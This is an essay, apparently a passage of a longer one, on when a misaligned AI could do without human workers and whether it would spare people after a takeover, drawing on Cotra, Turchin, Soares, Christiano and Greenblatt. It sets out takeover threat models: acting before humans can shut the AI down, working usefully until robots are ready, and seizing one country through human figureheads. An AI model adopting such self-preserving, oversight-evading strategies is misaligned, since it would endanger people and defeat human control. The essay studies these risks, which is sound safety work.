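The number of people needed might then hardly fall. Suppose ten million people keep the networks running and robots take over 99% of the work. The remaining 1% would require 100,000 full-time workers. But if production grew a hundredfold with the same technology, it would again require ten million. The AI would still depend on these people, even though they did only 1% of the work.

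This would keep Premise 1 true for an AI that wanted to maintain the larger economy. A smaller economy with 100,000 jobs might be enough for an AI that wanted only to survive. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks eventually, including those in industries too small to justify specialized machines.

### The forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

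Cotra's forecast relies on large gains in AI intelligence and on the simultaneous automation of software and physical work. Lee bases his largely on his experience as a journalist covering robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where robots delivered lunch. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but they are still not everywhere. He says Waymo's driverless taxis also basically work now but will take years to spread.

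People disagree in a similar way about economic growth. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that those who expect slow change point to leading economies, which have grown by about 2% a year for 100 to 150 years, even as electricity, television and computers arrived. Those who expect fast change point out that growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. They argue that it has sped up before and could do so again if machines replaced people in both mental and physical work. Estimates of how much AI will add to growth at its peak range from 0.3 percentage points to more than 1,000% a year.

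Lee named evidence that would change his mind. A rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest to him that self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon. The 2026 figures look like the beginning of such a rise, which favours Cotra's view. But Lee also wants to see improvements in the robots' capabilities, cost and ease of repair, and there is still little evidence on repair. Cotra would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

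### Getting by before full self-sufficiency

An AI could risk losing its human workers before it met Cotra's definition. It would only need to be confident enough that it could get a chip factory working before too many of its existing chips failed. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 record, about half of those chips would still work after five years.

Electricity is more urgent, but the AI could use supplies that people no longer consumed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that power stations have enough fuel to supply a whole country for ten days and that the AI's data centres use 5% of the electricity. If nobody else used any, the fuel could last

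10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 days

The AI would still need a good number of robots from the start to move the fuel to a few suitable power stations and keep a much smaller grid stable. If it began with 100,000 useful robots and doubled that number every year, it would have 3.2 million after five years. Whether that was enough to restart chip production would depend on how much of the old supply chain the AI could do without.

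An AI that waited until it was fully self-sufficient would be less likely to lose human work it still needed, but people might shut it down or build a rival in the meantime. The greater this risk seemed to the AI, the less prepared it would have to be before it acted. People might therefore lose much of the protection their work gives them well before an AI could do without them entirely.

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin argues that an AI could kill everyone without nanotechnology. Some accounts of extinction assume the AI would use microscopic robots that build things atom by atom and copy themselves. Turchin imagines a world where such robots are impossible and no AI is vastly more intelligent than people. An AI there could gain power in one country through human figureheads, have robots build more robots, and only then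 attack the rest of the world. The only part of this plan he considers essential is infrastructure that works without people.

Turchin suggests that building the infrastructure might take about a year, with chip factories the hardest part. That seems very short, since he also says the infrastructure would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. A single country would also lack many of the parts. Xataka reports that the consultancy McKinsey estimates China controls up to 90% of the supply of permanent magnets for robots' rotary joints and about 40% of precision bearings. Turchin accepts that the AI would be very exposed during construction, because such a large project would be hard to hide and other countries could attack it.

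### What would shorten the wait

Greater intelligence would help with most of these obstacles. A more intelligent AI could improve the software that controls robots, design better hands and motors, and reconstruct tacit knowledge more quickly. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that in the early 2030s AI will probably outperform the best human experts at every task that can be done remotely by computer. She thinks such AIs could use human labour to build robots. Within a year or two, those robots might be able to do all the work of making more AIs, though she is very uncertain how hard this would be.

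Physical work would limit the gain. Suppose reaching self-sufficiency takes five years of research and three years of construction. An AI that did the research twice as fast would cut the time from eight years to five and a half. Doing it a hundred times as fast would still leave just over three years, unless the AI found something quicker to build. Cotra credits Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, with the related point that improving AI software is only one of the feedback loops involved. The chips come from factories full of machines that other machines made, and so on down to the raw materials.

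Commercial automation would bring forward the time when an AI could do without people, whatever the AI intended. Robot makers want customers, chip makers want more output and AI companies want more chips. An AI that planned to turn against people would not have to persuade anyone to build robots to replace human workers. It could do useful work until the robots were ready, as the AI does in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. An AI with no such plan would end up with the same robots, and its successors might not share its goals.

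### Trade and insurance

Once an AI could manage without people, it would no longer have to spare them to keep itself running, but it might still gain from trading with them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares answers this point by comparing people to cows, which people keep partly because they do not know how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat, the number of cows may collapse. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise use a person's matter and energy to make a better trading partner, or a machine it would not have to pay.

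For example, suppose a person uses resources worth 10 units to the AI and produces goods worth 12, so the AI gains 2 units from the trade. If a machine could use the same resources to produce goods worth 40, the AI would gain 30. Trade with the person would still be profitable, but the AI would gain 28 units more by replacing them. Machines replaced Britain's working horses in this way.

Vinge suggested that an AI might instead keep people as insurance in case a disaster destroyed the machines. This seems a weak reason to treat many people well. If a few thousand people could revive the human species, as Vermeer believes, the AI would not need to keep eight billion. It might do better to store copies of itself in several protected places. People who rebuilt civilisation might also create an AI with quite different goals, and that would be of little use to the AI that had kept them alive.

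### The low cost of sparing people

An AI that had spread into space could probably keep people alive using a tiny part of its resources. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed in a reply to Soares that killing people would increase the resources an AI could obtain by between a trillionth and a billionth. The main drawback of keeping the Earth habitable would be slower industrial growth, and he expected a delay closer to a month than a year.

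Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this argument in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human body needs about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. But they argue that the AI would spare this energy only if it cared more about people, or about some consequence of their survival, than about anything else it could do with that energy. Similarly, most people don't buy sugar to feed the nearest anthill, though they could easily afford enough.

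They also dispute that leaving the Earth alone would be as easy as it sounds. The AI would start on Earth, where the oceans could cool its computers and the ground could supply material for spacecraft. If it later surrounded the Sun with solar panels, the Earth would freeze unless the AI let some sunlight through.

How much an AI would lose by sparing people still matters, because it determines how much the AI would have to care about them. Suppose the AI could achieve a total value of 1 with all its resources, and would lose one billionth of that by sparing people. It would spare them if it valued their survival at more than one billionth. An AI that valued their survival at one millionth would spare them even if the loss were almost a thousand times larger, but an AI that gave their survival no value would not accept a loss of even one trillionth. This is the same comparison as in Benson-Tilsen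 and Soares's theorem.

### Whether an AI would care a little

Christiano thinks it quite likely that an AI would care this much. Human societies willingly spend more than a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on things that bring them little benefit, such as protecting the environment, not killing strangers, and respecting gods they do not believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. He adds that a slight preference for people to die would be just as decisive.

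Soares believes that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it good goals overall. He accepts that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but it might satisfy that preference by making an improved imitation of them. Similarly, people who value nature might redesign it to stop wild animals from suffering, and the result could be quite unlike the original.

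The main evidence for Christiano's view is human kindness, but it comes from one species, and people also treat many animals badly when it saves them a little money. Soares bases his view on the many things an AI might care about other than people's actual survival. It is hard to derive a confident probability from either argument. Soares says he has not thought much about the question and is not confident that people would end up with nothing.

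Other beings might also value human survival and reward the AI for protecting it. The AI could meet them in space or reach agreement through acausal trade, in which the two sides never make contact but each predicts what the other would do. Christiano suggests that people could try a version of this themselves, by promising to simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity and to reward the ones that behave kindly. A real AI might then be kind in case it was in such a simulation. Soares finds some forms of trade with aliens plausible but is sceptical of the more elaborate arguments for cooperation, and an AI might dismiss them too.

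### When a little concern would not be enough

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research agrees that sparing people would use very little of an AI's eventual resources, probably less than a billionth even if the AI also preserved the Earth's environment. But keeping people in a shelter would use less than preserving the Earth, and keeping them only as computer simulations of their brains might use around a trillionth. An AI that cared only a little about people might choose one of these options.

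He describes several cases in which slight concern for people would not save them from rapid industrial growth. A very impatient AI, such as one that valued each day 10% less than the day before, might refuse a month's delay. But it would also have less interest in a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people.

Competition between AIs could also outweigh a slight concern for people. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by delaying their expansion for a few days, but one that paused while its rivals expanded might lose much of its share. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A self-sufficient AI with no rivals could therefore be safer for people than several fighting each other, even if they all had the same level of concern for people.

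Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AIs would have at least some motive to keep people alive and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough:

0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70%. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that do not want rapid growth, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills everyone at 15%. He then adds the risk that an AI actively wants people dead and the risk from the takeover itself, and estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die, with a 25% chance of human extinction. These figures are guesses from what he calls low-effort notes. One reader of the post put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make extinction much more likely.

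Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people in the takeover itself, because they would find it harder to secure control otherwise. But he notes that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. An AI that took over before it had enough robots would have reason both to kill the people who threatened it and to keep alive those who worked for it.
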